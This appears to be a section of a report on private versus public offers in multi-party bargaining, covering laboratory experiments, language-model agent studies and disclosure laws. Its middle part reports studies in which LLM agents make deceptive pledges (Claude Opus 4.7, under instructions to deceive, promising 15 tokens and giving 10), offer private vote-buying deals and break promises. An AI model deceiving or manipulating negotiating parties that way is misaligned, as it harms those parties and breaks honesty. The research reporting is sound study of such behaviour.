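Whether messages are public or private also affects lasting arrangements. In *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, Baron, Bowen and Nunnari had groups bargain repeatedly, with each period's outcome becoming the status quo for the next. When all messages were public, more coalitions included everyone and fewer consisted of a bare majority. Private messages had the opposite effect. Coalitions formed more often and lasted longer with either kind of message than with none.

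### When everyone has to agree

Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, repeated their first experiment but required all five members to accept. In theory, the proposer then has to give each of the other four 40 tokens and keeps 90. In this version, messages reduced the proposer's share from 64 tokens to 50 among proposals that passed at the first vote in the last five games, and 94% of those proposals with messages were exactly equal splits.

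| Experiment | Votes needed | Proposer's share without messages | With messages | In theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agranov and Tergiman, majority | 3 of 5 | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| Baranski and Kagel, voters can't talk to each other | 2 of 3 | 49% | 63% | 67% |
| Baranski and Kagel, voters can talk to each other | 2 of 3 | 49% | 59% | 67% |
| Baranski and Haas, messages before the proposal | 2 of 3 | 49% | 51% | 67% |
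| Agranov and Tergiman, unanimity | 5 of 5 | 26% | 20% | 36% |

The reversal happens because a proposer who needs every vote can't leave anyone out, so nobody has a reason to undercut the others by privately offering to accept less. The students could still write privately, but at least 90% of those who discussed the game wrote only to the whole group. Four in five conversations included an appeal to fairness.

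Proposers lost less from this than the table suggests. Without messages, groups rejected 44% of first proposals, and each rejection reduced the tokens available by a fifth. With messages, they rejected about 7%. Including deals reached after a delay, proposers kept an average of 52 tokens without messages and 49.5 with them, which is no clear difference. The non-proposer who received the most went from 40 tokens to 49, mainly because groups lost fewer tokens to rejections.

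One remedy for divide and conquer was an agreement that binds nobody until everyone accepts, and this experiment suggests that people can use such a veto well if they can talk. The landlord's need for both signatures doesn't give Anna the same protection. She can refuse, but she can't stop Ben from leaving, whereas at UCLA one refusal left all five members in the same position. Those five also had an obvious fair split, since a token was worth the same to each. People who value a deal differently might find it harder to settle, and each could then use the veto to hold out for more.

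### A supplier and two shops

Experiments on secret offers have mostly used a market like the one in the wine example, where the supplier can't promise one shop that it won't sell more to the other. In the experiment by Martin and colleagues, public offers largely solved this problem, but with secret offers the supplier and the two shops together earned only about two thirds of the maximum possible. This supports the theory's main claim.

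In *Communication in vertical markets*, Moellers, Normann and Snyder (2017) kept offers secret but let the players talk before the supplier made its offers. Private messages between the supplier and each shop cut the gap between actual output and the most profitable level by about half, even though nobody could enforce a promise and the supplier could have used the messages to plot with one shop against the other. When all three could read every message, about half of the remaining gap also closed. In the wine example, where the most profitable number is 12 crates, output would fall from 16 crates to 14 with private talk and to 13 with open talk.

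The commitment problem appears with real people, but it is milder than the theory with passive beliefs implies, because people put some trust in promises they can't enforce. The suppliers who kept output down tended to write about what both shops were getting and the market price. Some attempts to keep output down failed because a player tried to arrange an exclusive deal for the whole quantity, but nothing stopped the supplier from also selling to the other shop.

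The supplier earned about the same with messages as without them, and almost all of the extra money went to the shops. Moellers and colleagues explain this with a simple bargaining model. Without messages, the supplier makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but when the shops can answer, the two sides haggle over the payment. A private channel therefore doesn't always favor the side that makes the offers.

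The shops gained at the expense of their customers, who would have less to buy and pay higher prices. Moellers and colleagues warn that open discussion between a supplier and competing shops can restrain competition in the same way as a merger. A rule that lets the parties read all of a negotiator's messages could therefore help those parties but hurt people outside the talks.

Talk among the buyers alone has been better for competition. Moellers and colleagues cite two experiments, by Landeo and Spier (2009) and Smith (2011), on exclusive contracts that keep a rival seller out of the market. In both, exclusion became less common when the buyers could talk to one another. Those buyers had more to gain from refusing together than the voters in Ohio did, because keeping the market open to a cheaper seller benefits all of them.

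## Language-model agents in multi-party negotiation with private channels

Experiments with language models can show how an AI system behaves as the negotiator, and they let researchers read every private message. Students in a laboratory can play the parties well enough, but they can't stand in for the AI negotiator. Researchers have often borrowed the games for the language-model experiments from work on cooperation, though, which limits what we can learn from them about tailored offers.

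### Diplomacy, where every deal is private

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centers, which support their military units. A player wins outright by holding 18 of them. Before each set of moves, any player can exchange private messages with any other. Everyone then submits orders at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. A player with two neighbors can therefore promise each of them help against the other.

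Meta's Cicero (2022), which combined a language model with a program for strategic reasoning, competed successfully against people at Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate privately. Its results don't show how much the private talks contributed, because players can also win through good moves. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of planning and social reasoning, reported that language models did worse at Diplomacy when they could negotiate.

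Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a small language model to label the messages in about 4,000 online games between people. The labels covered eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. Players who used a tactic in a given game year tended to gain more supply centers that year. The correlations were modest, and were highest for messages about moves (0.24) and rapport (0.20). They don't show that the messages caused the gains, because players who care about a game probably write more and also plan better.

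Three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters then wrote replies to the last message in private conversations sampled from 1,000 points in these games. All three offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Training on 18,420 messages from players whose positions were improving made the models' style more human. But the models never played a full game, so we don't know whether the new style would have improved their results.

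The study also did not compare what a player told different neighbors. A player who promised France and Germany incompatible things would get the same labels as one who was honest with both. The human games probably contain many such conflicting promises, so they could at least show how often people make them and whether doing so helps them.

### Public and private messages among five agents

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) kept a game fixed and changed who could read the messages. Five agents each get 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally. An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it puts in, so it does best by contributing nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one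 contributes.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus each played in groups of five copies of the same model. All six were well behind the best models available in 2026. The table shows their average results over 20 rounds. The contributions and the rules of the game determine the earnings.

| Messages | How often an agent contributed anything | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
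|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5.9 | 23.6 |
| Public only | 92% | 14.5 | 28.7 |
| Private only | 70% | 9.5 | 25.7 |
| Public and private | 92% | 14.7 | 28.8 |

Private messages raised contributions less than half as much as public ones did. Adding a private channel to a public one made almost no difference. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms, while private ones allow side deals and unenforceable promises. A simpler possibility is that the results reflect audience size as much as privacy, because an agent could write privately to only one other agent per round, while its public message reached all four.

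The results are also noisy. Two experiments without messages had no other obvious difference, yet Gemini contributed something 55.5% of the time in the first and 96% in the second, while DeepSeek did so 97% and 64% of the time. Seyedin and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of a few points, but these gaps are far bigger. In the first experiment, Gemini contributed less often with private messages (31.5%) than with no messages (55.5%), but this finding deserves little weight because the two experiments without messages differed by more. The advantage of public over private messages is more credible because all six models contributed more on average when messages were public.

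Nobody in this game makes an offer, and everyone gets the same share of the pool. The result is therefore some evidence about how groups cooperate, but not about who would gain if one agent bargained with the rest.

### Buying votes in private

In other runs, the group has a manager, who sees what each agent contributed and can spend up to 10 tokens a round on rewards and 10 on penalties. Each token spent comes out of the manager's earnings and adds or removes three tokens for the recipient. The agents elect a manager every five rounds. Before each election, candidates can send private messages to individual voters, so a candidate could promise one voter a large reward and another a small one without either voter knowing what the other was offered.

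The manager's job is worth little without a salary. With a salary of 5 tokens a round, a manager collects 25 before the next election. The manager could spend 6 of those on each of two voters, which would give each voter 18 tokens and leave the manager with 13. As expected, the salary led to more deals. The table gives private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round).

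| Model | No salary | Salary of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Claude offered surprisingly many deals for an unpaid job, perhaps partly because Seyedin and colleagues counted deals generously. They define a deal offer as an explicit exchange of a vote for a reward. But in one of their examples, Claude only says that it would reward those who cooperate and asks for the recipient's vote, which it could have said to any voter. In another, Qwen offers to contribute 10 tokens if the recipient does the same, with no vote involved. They classified the messages using pattern matching and a small language model, and nobody had checked the results against human judgment.

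The agents rarely kept these deals. Both sides honored only 18% of those that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from promise to outcome. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%, which leaves 10% unexplained. The students at UCLA nearly always kept to the price they had named, but they could see the proposed division before voting, whereas the agent voters had to trust a candidate to pay later. The low figure is a reason to doubt unenforceable promises between models, but it matters less for a negotiator who offers a signed contract or a price payable at once.

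Deals may not have decided many elections, since groups of five copies of the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to challengers splitting the opposing vote, which let the incumbent win without a majority.

The study also varied who saw the manager's rewards and penalties. Either everyone saw them, only the recipient did, or the recipient saw the loss without learning who had caused it. This comes close to comparing public and private offers, because a manager who acts in secret can favor one worker without the others finding out. But the study measured how often agents contributed much less than they had said they would. For Claude, this rate rose from 0% when everyone could see to 0.6% when only the recipient could, and to 2.0% when penalties were anonymous. For Grok, the figures were 0%,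 2.6% and 4.3%. Qwen's rate was about a fifth both when penalties were public and when they were anonymous. These are small changes from a few runs. The records would also show whether managers favored some workers more when workers couldn't compare their treatment, which is the more interesting question here.

### One deceiver and five listeners

A negotiator with several private channels can tell each party a different story. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) describes a game called Village Commons in which an agent could do this. Six agents play eight rounds with a common pool like the one above, multiplied by 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8. Each round starts with private messages between pairs, followed by a public discussion. The agents then contribute and vote on penalties. They can also pledge an amount in advance or pay to inspect one another.

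Across 540 games, the model under test held one seat, and cheaper models that stayed the same throughout held the other five. The models tested were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the software identifiers listed for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

The instructions had a much bigger effect than the multiplier or any mention of a bonus. Grok withheld none of its tokens when the instructions forbade manipulation and 96% under the most permissive ones, where Gemini also withheld nearly everything. But the permissive instructions actually ordered the model to deceive, giving it a secret goal of maximizing its tokens through deception and directing it to promise high contributions and give less. Because the models were following orders, the high rates are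 weak evidence of what they would do if their owners simply asked them to earn as much as possible.

Zaman and colleagues print the first round of one game in which Claude Opus 4.7 had these instructions. In differently worded private messages, it told each of the other five players that it would pledge 15 tokens and hoped they would contribute as much. It repeated the pledge in public and then contributed 10. So it deceived all five in the same way and didn't play them off against one another.

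Opus gained 3.5 tokens in that round by breaking its pledge, and each of the others lost 1.5. Over the whole game, it fell short of its pledges by an average of 7.5 tokens a round, and nobody's free-riding drew a public accusation. In the opening round, only one agent inspected Opus, while two inspected a player who had openly pledged only 12 and kept its word.

One game chosen as an illustration can't show how often models tell different parties different things. The deceiver in this game also has little reason to do so. It wants everyone to contribute a lot, so it can tell them all the same story, and contradictory private pledges could be exposed in the public discussion a moment later. Anna and Ben's landlord would face no such discussion. Every version of the game also had private messages, so the results can't show how much the private channel helped the deceiver.

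Any of these results may fail to carry over to negotiation. Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated others in Village Commons and in four other tasks, including bargaining and sales. A model's rank in one task barely predicted its rank in another. The average correlation was 0.055, though each correlation is very rough with only six models. Still, a model that behaves well with a common pool may not behave well when it sells a car or buys out tenants.

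### Who knows the reservation values

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied what agents knew about one another's values while keeping the markets and rules the same, whereas the experiments described so far vary messages or instructions. The ten models tested include GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so these results are by far the most current.

In the simplest game, a buyer and a seller bargain over one item. With only two messages, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. When GPT-5.1 played both sides, knowing each other's exact reservation values greatly helped the side making the offer and did not help the other. Sellers who made the offer got an average of 69% of the surplus in completed deals when both sides knew only that some price would suit both, and 97% when both knew the exact values. When the buyer made the offer, the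 same information cut the seller's share from 27% to less than 1%.

The pattern was similar when only the seller received the exact values. Sellers who made the only offer did better than they did with the vaguer information in all ten models, but sellers who had to respond did no better in nine of them. Longer conversations gave more mixed results. A negotiator that makes private offers to several parties normally has both advantages, better information and the first move.

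The game with the most agents was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price without any conversation. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and it costs the seller 20. If both know this and each tries to take most of the surplus, the buyer might bid 30 and the seller ask 70, and they would lose a trade worth 60.

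In the experiment, agents that knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked realized 94.6% of the possible gains when they were copies of Claude Opus 5.5, and 97.4% when they were copies of Grok 4.7. When every agent knew everyone's exact values, the figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. Gains fell for nine of the ten models. The agents mostly still ranked themselves correctly, but they asked for too much. In a smaller test with four models, giving exact values only to the sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to the buyers lowered it.

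This result is not evidence against publishing a negotiator's offers, because the auction revealed what people would accept, which a party would want to hide, while a disclosure rule reveals what the negotiator has proposed. The agents also had no chance to revise their prices, and Erdogan and colleagues ran all the models at low reasoning effort. With more reasoning or a second round, many of the lost trades might have gone through.

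Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the values to a mediator. Two agents hold different amounts of two goods, and each wants more of the good the other has plenty of. In one version, they bargained directly, each for its own gain. In the other, a third copy of the same model was told to propose a single exchange that would maximize their total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. In direct bargaining, the total gain was higher for all four models when the agents knew only which good the other preferred than when they knew exact values. The mediator did best with exact values, coming close to the maximum.

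We can't credit this result to giving one trusted intermediary everyone's reservation value, because the mediator also had a different goal and a different way of communicating, as Erdogan and colleagues point out. The goal matters a great deal, since a mediator that knows everyone's values and proposes terms for them to accept or refuse is in nearly the same position as this report's negotiator. If it were instructed to earn as much as possible for its owner and could take a cut of each exchange, the same knowledge would help it leave both sides with almost nothing.

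### What the experiments leave open

The table compares the experiments on the two features that matter most for private tailored offers.

| Experiment | Agents | Who can read messages | Changes privacy alone? | One agent makes separate offers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Diplomacy replies | 2 | The two agents | No | No |
| Seyedin and colleagues, common pool | 5 | Nobody, everyone, one recipient, or a mix | Yes, apart from reach | No |
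| Seyedin and colleagues, elections | 5 | Everyone or one recipient | No | Yes, but not compared across voters |
| Zaman and colleagues, Village Commons | 6 | Everyone or one recipient | No | No, only pledges |
| Erdogan and colleagues, auctions | 6 | No messages | No, changes who knows values | No |
| Erdogan and colleagues, mediator | 3 | No conversation | No, changes what the mediator knows | No, one proposal for both |

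Only the common-pool game comes close to isolating the effect of privacy, and it has no negotiator. In the elections, candidates can make each voter a separate private offer, but the voters always have the same channels, and the study counts offers but doesn't measure whether they fit the voter. None of these experiments measures how much more of the surplus a negotiator gets when the other parties can't see what it is doing.

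### The missing experiment

An experiment to measure this would need one negotiator, at least two parties, and reservation values known to the researchers. It could use this report's two running examples, because the theoretical predictions for them differ.

In the price example, a seller talks to three buyers in separate channels, and the researchers draw new values for the buyers in each game so that the seller has to work them out. The experiment would compare four conditions, in which the seller sets either one price for everyone or a separate price for each buyer, and the prices are either public or private. In theory, separate prices should earn the seller more, and publishing them should make no difference. If private prices earned the seller more than public ones, the cause would have to lie outside that theory. Perhaps buyers refuse a price of 90 when they see that somebody else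 is paying 36, or perhaps the seller invents a rival bid that nobody can check.

All the buyers should be copies of the same model. Otherwise, prices might differ only because some buyers give in more easily, as happened when OpenAI's o3 haggled with other models. Researchers could then check whether the seller charges more when the item is worth more to the buyer. A seller that charges 90 cents more for each extra dollar of value is tailoring its prices closely, and one that charges every buyer the same isn't tailoring them at all.

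The house example would test secrecy in a case where it should matter. Under private offers, the price of the leases depends on how likely each tenant thinks the other is to sign, so the researchers should ask both tenants for that probability just before they decide. At 25%, the two leases cost the landlord 16, which is more than the site is worth. If private conversation raised the probability to 60%, they would cost 10.40, and the landlord would buy them and demolish the house. Running the same game with a landlord that can send offers but no other messages would show how much of the change came from conversation.

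A third version would let the tenants write to each other. Because the researchers see every channel, they could also count contradictory statements, such as claims to each tenant that the other has already signed when neither has. The deceiver in Village Commons had little reason to do this, but a deceiver would benefit from it here.

The result could easily depend on the details of the set-up. A strong negotiator facing weaker parties, as in Village Commons, is closer to the situation people worry about than five copies of one model. An experiment can avoid the common-pool game's problem with reach by letting the negotiator write to every party in every condition and changing only who else can read the messages. The negotiator's knowledge should range from nothing to exact values, as in the work of Erdogan and colleagues, since a model that can't estimate values won't show what a better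 one would do with them. The main instruction should be to earn as much as possible, since a business would plausibly give that instruction. Other versions could forbid or allow deception, given how strongly instructions affected the models in Village Commons.

Measuring the effect of secrecy would also take many more games per condition than these studies ran. If the negotiator's share of the surplus has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 250 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. With five games per condition, they could reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more. A few thousand short conversations between language models should be affordable at current prices.

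Language models may not react to a low offer as people do, which is harder to fix. To check, three language models could play Baranski and Kagel's game, in which students divided $30, to see whether private messages help the proposer as much as they helped student proposers. An AI proposer could then face two human voters. With private messages, student proposers already came close to the theoretical maximum, so an AI system could do much better only by getting a vote for clearly less than $10. The students distrusted the lowest bids from voters, so an AI system that could tell which of those voters meant it would have an advantage.

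## Mandatory disclosure of all offers

Some laws already require partial disclosure. Whoever drafts a full disclosure rule has to decide whether the negotiator must show its offers, the acceptances or every message, and whether to show them only to the parties or to the public. The drafter also has to decide whether disclosure happens at once or only after everybody has signed, and whether it names each party or gives only counts and averages. Anna and Ben's case shows how much these choices matter.

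### Anna and Ben under disclosure

Suppose the landlord offers each tenant 2 and falsely tells each that the other has already signed. If the offers are secret, tenants who believe this sign for a total of 4. Wary tenants, who disbelieve it and expect each other to stay, refuse anything below 10 and keep leases worth 20.

If the landlord must immediately post every offer and signature on a board in the hall, Anna can see that Ben hasn't signed, so the landlord can't deceive her by claiming he has. The landlord can still divide and conquer by openly offering Anna 10 and Ben 2, so the two leases cost 12 in total. That is 8 more than trusting tenants would receive without disclosure, and 8 less than wary ones would.

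If the board shows only the offers, the landlord can still falsely tell each tenant that the other has accepted. Both tenants see two offers of 2, which is consistent with the lie. If they don't believe it, the landlord can openly offer 10 to one and 2 to the other instead. This is the worst rule for the tenants because it lets the landlord either deceive or divide them.

| What the tenants can see | Trusting tenants end up with | Wary tenants end up with |
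|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 20 (the house stays up) |
| Offers only | 4 | 12 |
| Acceptances only | 12 | 12 |
| Offers and acceptances | 12 | 12 |

The table probably overstates how much wary tenants get when offers can be secret. Even without a disclosure rule, the landlord can buy Anna's lease for 10 and then show Ben her signed contract. If Ben trusts the document, he accepts 2, and the two tenants get only 12 in total. They get 20 only if the landlord can't prove that it has bought Anna's lease.

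The figure of 12 is based on the landlord making each tenant a single offer. If the landlord can make further offers, visible signatures help it. It offers Anna 2 and tells her, truthfully, that if she refuses, it will buy Ben's lease for 10 and then offer her 2 again. The threat is credible because the landlord would still make 3 by carrying it out. Anna gets 2 in either case, so she may as well sign now. Ben sees her signature and also accepts 2, so the landlord pays 4 in total without telling a lie. A rule that makes acceptances visible therefore needs a second rule requiring the landlord to make its offers only once, to both tenants at the same time.

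Late disclosure does little to help these tenants. Suppose the landlord posts the signatures only after both tenants have signed for 2, and each then has a week to withdraw. Anna can see from the dates that the landlord lied to her. But Ben really has signed by now, so if she withdraws alone, her lease is worth 2, which is what the landlord is paying her. Discovering the lie would help only if it voided both contracts at once.

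Showing every message would reveal more than a list of signatures, which can't disprove a prediction. If the landlord told each tenant that the other was going to leave, Anna could read its messages to Ben and at least see that he was hearing the same thing about her. But in the laboratory market with one supplier and two shops, open messages helped the firms restrict output at their customers' expense.

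### The three buyers under disclosure

Disclosure alone changes nothing in the price example, because each buyer can still only accept or refuse. It becomes useful when buyers can act on the three published prices. If they can resell, the buyer with a value of 40 can buy three items and sell two of them to the others for 45 each. The seller would then do better to return to a single price of 70, which leaves the buyers with 30. A right to demand equal terms has the same result. Buyers could do even better if they can refuse together. If all three agree to pay no more than 40, the seller must choose between 120 and nothing, and the buyers keep 90 if the seller accepts. The agreement holds only if the buyer with a value of 100 would really go without the item rather than pay 99 for it.

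Buyers who can haggle can also use published prices to estimate the seller's costs. Suppose a buyer and seller settle on a price halfway between the buyer's value for the item and what she thinks it costs to supply. A buyer who values the item at 100 and thinks it costs 60 to supply pays 80. If she learns that someone else paid 20, she knows that the cost is probably no more than 20, and she can hold out for a price of 60.

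### Hospitals that could see what others paid

Hospitals appear to use price information in this way. Grennan and Swanson (2019), in *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, studied US hospitals that subscribed to a price database from the ECRI Institute, a research non-profit. Members could see the average and lowest prices other hospitals had paid for the same product, and could look up individual purchases without the buyers' names. Hospitals joined at different times between 2009 and 2014, and each supplied a year of earlier purchase records, so Grennan and Swanson could compare price changes at a new member with those at hospitals that joined earlier or later.

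The most detailed results concern 508 hospitals that bought coronary stents, the small tubes that hold a heart artery open. Before the hospitals had access to the database, they paid an average of about $1,615 per stent. Access lowered the price by only $3 on average, which could be chance. But it lowered the price by $27 where a hospital had been paying more for a brand than four fifths of the other hospitals buying it, and by $71 where that hospital also bought the brand in large volumes.

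Prices for a new brand of stent took several months to build up in the database, so members at first negotiated without them. During that time, membership had no clear effect on prices. The fall of about $30 among high-priced purchases appeared once members could see what others were paying. This fits the idea that prices fell because hospitals were learning how low a supplier would go. It fits less well with the alternative Grennan and Swanson considered, that managers used the database to monitor their purchasing staff more closely.

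Existing contracts limited the savings, because hospitals renegotiated in only 9% of the monthly records. When a hospital with high prices renegotiated, access to the database lowered its price by about $75.

A supplier also has a reason to refuse a low price if other hospitals will see it. Grennan and Swanson looked for this effect across 52 product categories. For devices that doctors tend to choose themselves, such as stents and artificial hips, prices in the most expensive fifth fell by 3.3%, and those in the cheapest fifth rose by 1.4%. The rise is weak evidence, because it became a fall of 0.7% when they analyzed each fifth separately. The database covered only about 17% of US hospitals. A supplier would have more reason to refuse discounts if every hospital could see them, so mandatory disclosure might work less well than this voluntary database.

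### Why an employer refuses a raise that others will see

*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) centers on the same reason to refuse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten people do the same job. Each produces 30 an hour, would work for 20 and currently earns 20. One of them asks for 25 and threatens to leave.

If pay is secret, the raise costs the employer 5 an hour and losing her costs 10, so the employer gives in. If her nine colleagues will see the raise and insist on the same, giving in costs 50, so the employer would rather lose her. Visible pay therefore makes the employer's refusal credible. She can work this out too, so she stays for 20.

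In its summary of the research, *A Case for Pay Secrecy* (Blumkin, Lagziel and Margalioth, 2022) says that workers' behavior adds to the effect. Employees worry less about getting a high starting wage when they know they can renegotiate as soon as a colleague gets a raise. The employer can in effect commit itself to a maximum wage, which each worker then takes or leaves.

An earlier version of the research, *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019), used data from online markets for low-skill temporary jobs with different levels of transparency. Under transparency, wages were more equal but lower, and employers hired more people. In an online field experiment, employers' profits rose by 27%. The later research also drew on US state laws, introduced between 2004 and 2016, that made it easier for coworkers to talk about pay. It again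 concluded that transparency lowers average wages, but less so where workers have little individual bargaining power, for instance because a union bargains for all of them.

In the example, the cost of a concession grows with the number of people who will see it. With 199 colleagues instead of nine, the raise of 5 would cost 1,000. An AI system that bargains with thousands of people could truthfully tell each of them that any concession would have to go to everybody. If offers were secret, it could still say this, but people would have little reason to believe it.

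But the workers in these markets were bargaining with human managers, and a worker who could have talked her manager up to 25 is worse off when everyone gets 20. If a superhuman negotiator would have secretly held her to 20 anyway, she loses nothing from disclosure. The better the negotiator already is at finding reservation values, the less this finding counts against a disclosure rule.

### Concrete in Denmark

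In October 1993 Denmark's antitrust authority, the Competition Council, decided to publish the prices that named firms charged for ready-mixed concrete. The firms had public list prices but gave individual customers large confidential discounts. The Council hoped that builders who knew about the discounts would shop around and push prices down.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, describe what followed. The Council collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. Each quarter, with a delay of about three months, it published each plant's list price, average price and the average of the plant's five lowest prices. Within a year, average prices for these grades had risen by 15% to 20%, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. Four plants serving the same market in and around Aarhus raised their prices by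 20% to 25% between April and July 1994; the first figures had come out on 8 April. Their prices had differed from their common average by as much as 30%, and ended up within about 2% to 4% of it.

Albaek and colleagues think publication made it easier for the firms to avoid competing. A firm that quietly gives a builder 10% off can win the order without its rivals learning the price. Every firm knows the others can do this, so none can rely on them to keep prices high. Once a newsletter publishes the discounts, rivals can respond with their own, and the firm that discounted first gains little.

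They also considered more ordinary explanations. Construction was recovering, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was over 50% higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41% of their production capacity, so a capacity shortage in 1994 is unlikely. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper.

Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the Council published nothing, which is a serious gap in the evidence. The differences among the three regions help a little. Prices rose much less around Copenhagen, where the sample covered only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996, after noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen. Albaek and colleagues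 also cite two studies of US railroads that found freight rates rose after Congress required disclosure of contract terms.

Anna and Ben's landlord has no rival to coordinate with, so the Danish case isn't evidence about a lone negotiator. It is relevant when several firms' AI systems sell in the same market, since these systems could read a new price list and respond within seconds. It is also relevant when the parties receiving the offers compete. If a retailer's purchasing system had to show its two hundred suppliers all the offers, each supplier could see who had given a discount. This might protect the suppliers from a very good negotiator, but shoppers could pay higher prices as a result.

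### What the parties lose when others can see

Publishing a tailored offer more or less publishes the negotiator's estimate of what the recipient would accept. If the seller in the price example has to post 100, 70 and 40 beside the buyers' names, every other seller learns what these people can pay. The buyers' replies reveal even more. If the middle buyer refuses 75 and then accepts 68, later sellers can narrow that buyer's limit to between 68 and 75. Mandatory disclosure could therefore help later negotiators learn about the people it is meant to protect.

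People also seem to care about this kind of privacy for its own sake. Blumkin and colleagues describe a field experiment by Cullen and Perez-Truglia with 2,060 employees of a large bank. Some would have given up days' or even weeks' salary to learn what their peers or managers earned. Yet when the researchers told an employee about salaries, the information didn't spread even to that employee's closest peers. People may want to keep their own pay private even more than they want to know what others earn.

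Confidential terms can also make a deal possible. A seller may be willing to sell to the third buyer for 40 only if the other two never find out. If they can demand the same price, the seller drops the third buyer and charges 70, and the gain of 40 from that sale is lost.

Resentment can stop deals too. Blumkin and colleagues model a firm whose workers lose motivation when their teammates earn more, and find that pay secrecy may benefit both the firm and its workers. Some of the evidence they review supports the assumption about resentment. In Breza and colleagues' experiment with 378 manufacturing workers in India, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points when workers couldn't easily observe each other's productivity. Even the better-paid workers came in less often. Unequal pay had no discernible effect when workers could clearly see that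 their higher-paid colleagues produced more.

A negotiator that had to disclose its offers could therefore avoid some resentment by giving good reasons for the differences. But "the other tenant seemed more likely to refuse" is not a reason that would satisfy Ben. If he sees that Anna is getting 10 and would rather stay in the cold house than take less than 5, the two leases would cost the landlord 15 and the demolition would no longer be profitable. Ben's resentment prevents a wasteful deal here, whereas losing the sale to the third buyer would be a real loss. The objection that some deals need secrecy is strong only when those deals are worth making.

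### Delay, averages and a smaller audience

Defenders of disclosure can answer these objections by limiting what the negotiator reveals, for example by delaying publication until the information is less useful to outsiders. The Danish Council published its figures about three months late, and prices still rose, probably because the same few plants competed for orders every quarter. Delay should work better for one-time deals, where last year's price is little help in predicting next year's. But the parties to a one-time deal need the information before they sign, so they would have to see it earlier than everyone else.

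Another possibility is to publish averages without names. The hospital database shows that a buyer can learn a lot from records that don't identify the other buyers. Averages might also weaken the employer's excuse for refusing a raise. If the ten workers could see only their average pay, a raise of 5 for one of them would move it from 20 to 20.50, and the others could not tell who had received what. But an average hides very little in a small group. With two tenants, Anna can double the average and subtract her own offer to find Ben's.

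The negotiator could also show the terms only to the parties. If only builders had seen the concrete prices, the plants would have found it harder to watch each other's prices, although a builder could still show a rival plant a low price to get a lower one. This limit would not help the workers, because their employer could still credibly refuse a raise that their colleagues would see. It would also fail where the parties compete with each other, as the retailer's suppliers do.

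A narrow rule could be enough for Anna and Ben. To check whether the other has signed, each needs an up-to-date list of signatures but not the sums. The landlord could still pay one of them 10 and the other 2, but could no longer lie about who has signed. The list would have to be accurate, though, and Anna can check only her own entry by herself. In a building with ten tenants, a running count of signatures might be enough.

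## Disclosure duties already in law

The Danish newsletter showed builders what other customers were paying. Recent laws on personalized prices only require a seller to tell a buyer that it used personal data to set the price, not what it offered anyone else.

### A sentence beside the price

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. Under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, a business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price must display this sentence next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Insurers and many financial firms are exempt. If a business breaks the rule, the state attorney general must first send a letter demanding that it stop. If the business continues, a court can fine it up to $1,000 per violation.

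Suppose the seller in the price example obeys this law. One buyer sees a price of 100, another sees 70 and the third sees 40, with the same sentence beside each price. The buyer who pays 100 can't tell whether that is the highest price or the lowest.

In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, published a draft for comment, the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*. Under the draft, a seller should disclose that a price is personalized, the basis for personalizing it and the types of data used if consumers reasonably expect that their personal data will not affect the price. The FTC argues that failing to disclose this in such cases is probably unfair or deceptive under existing law.

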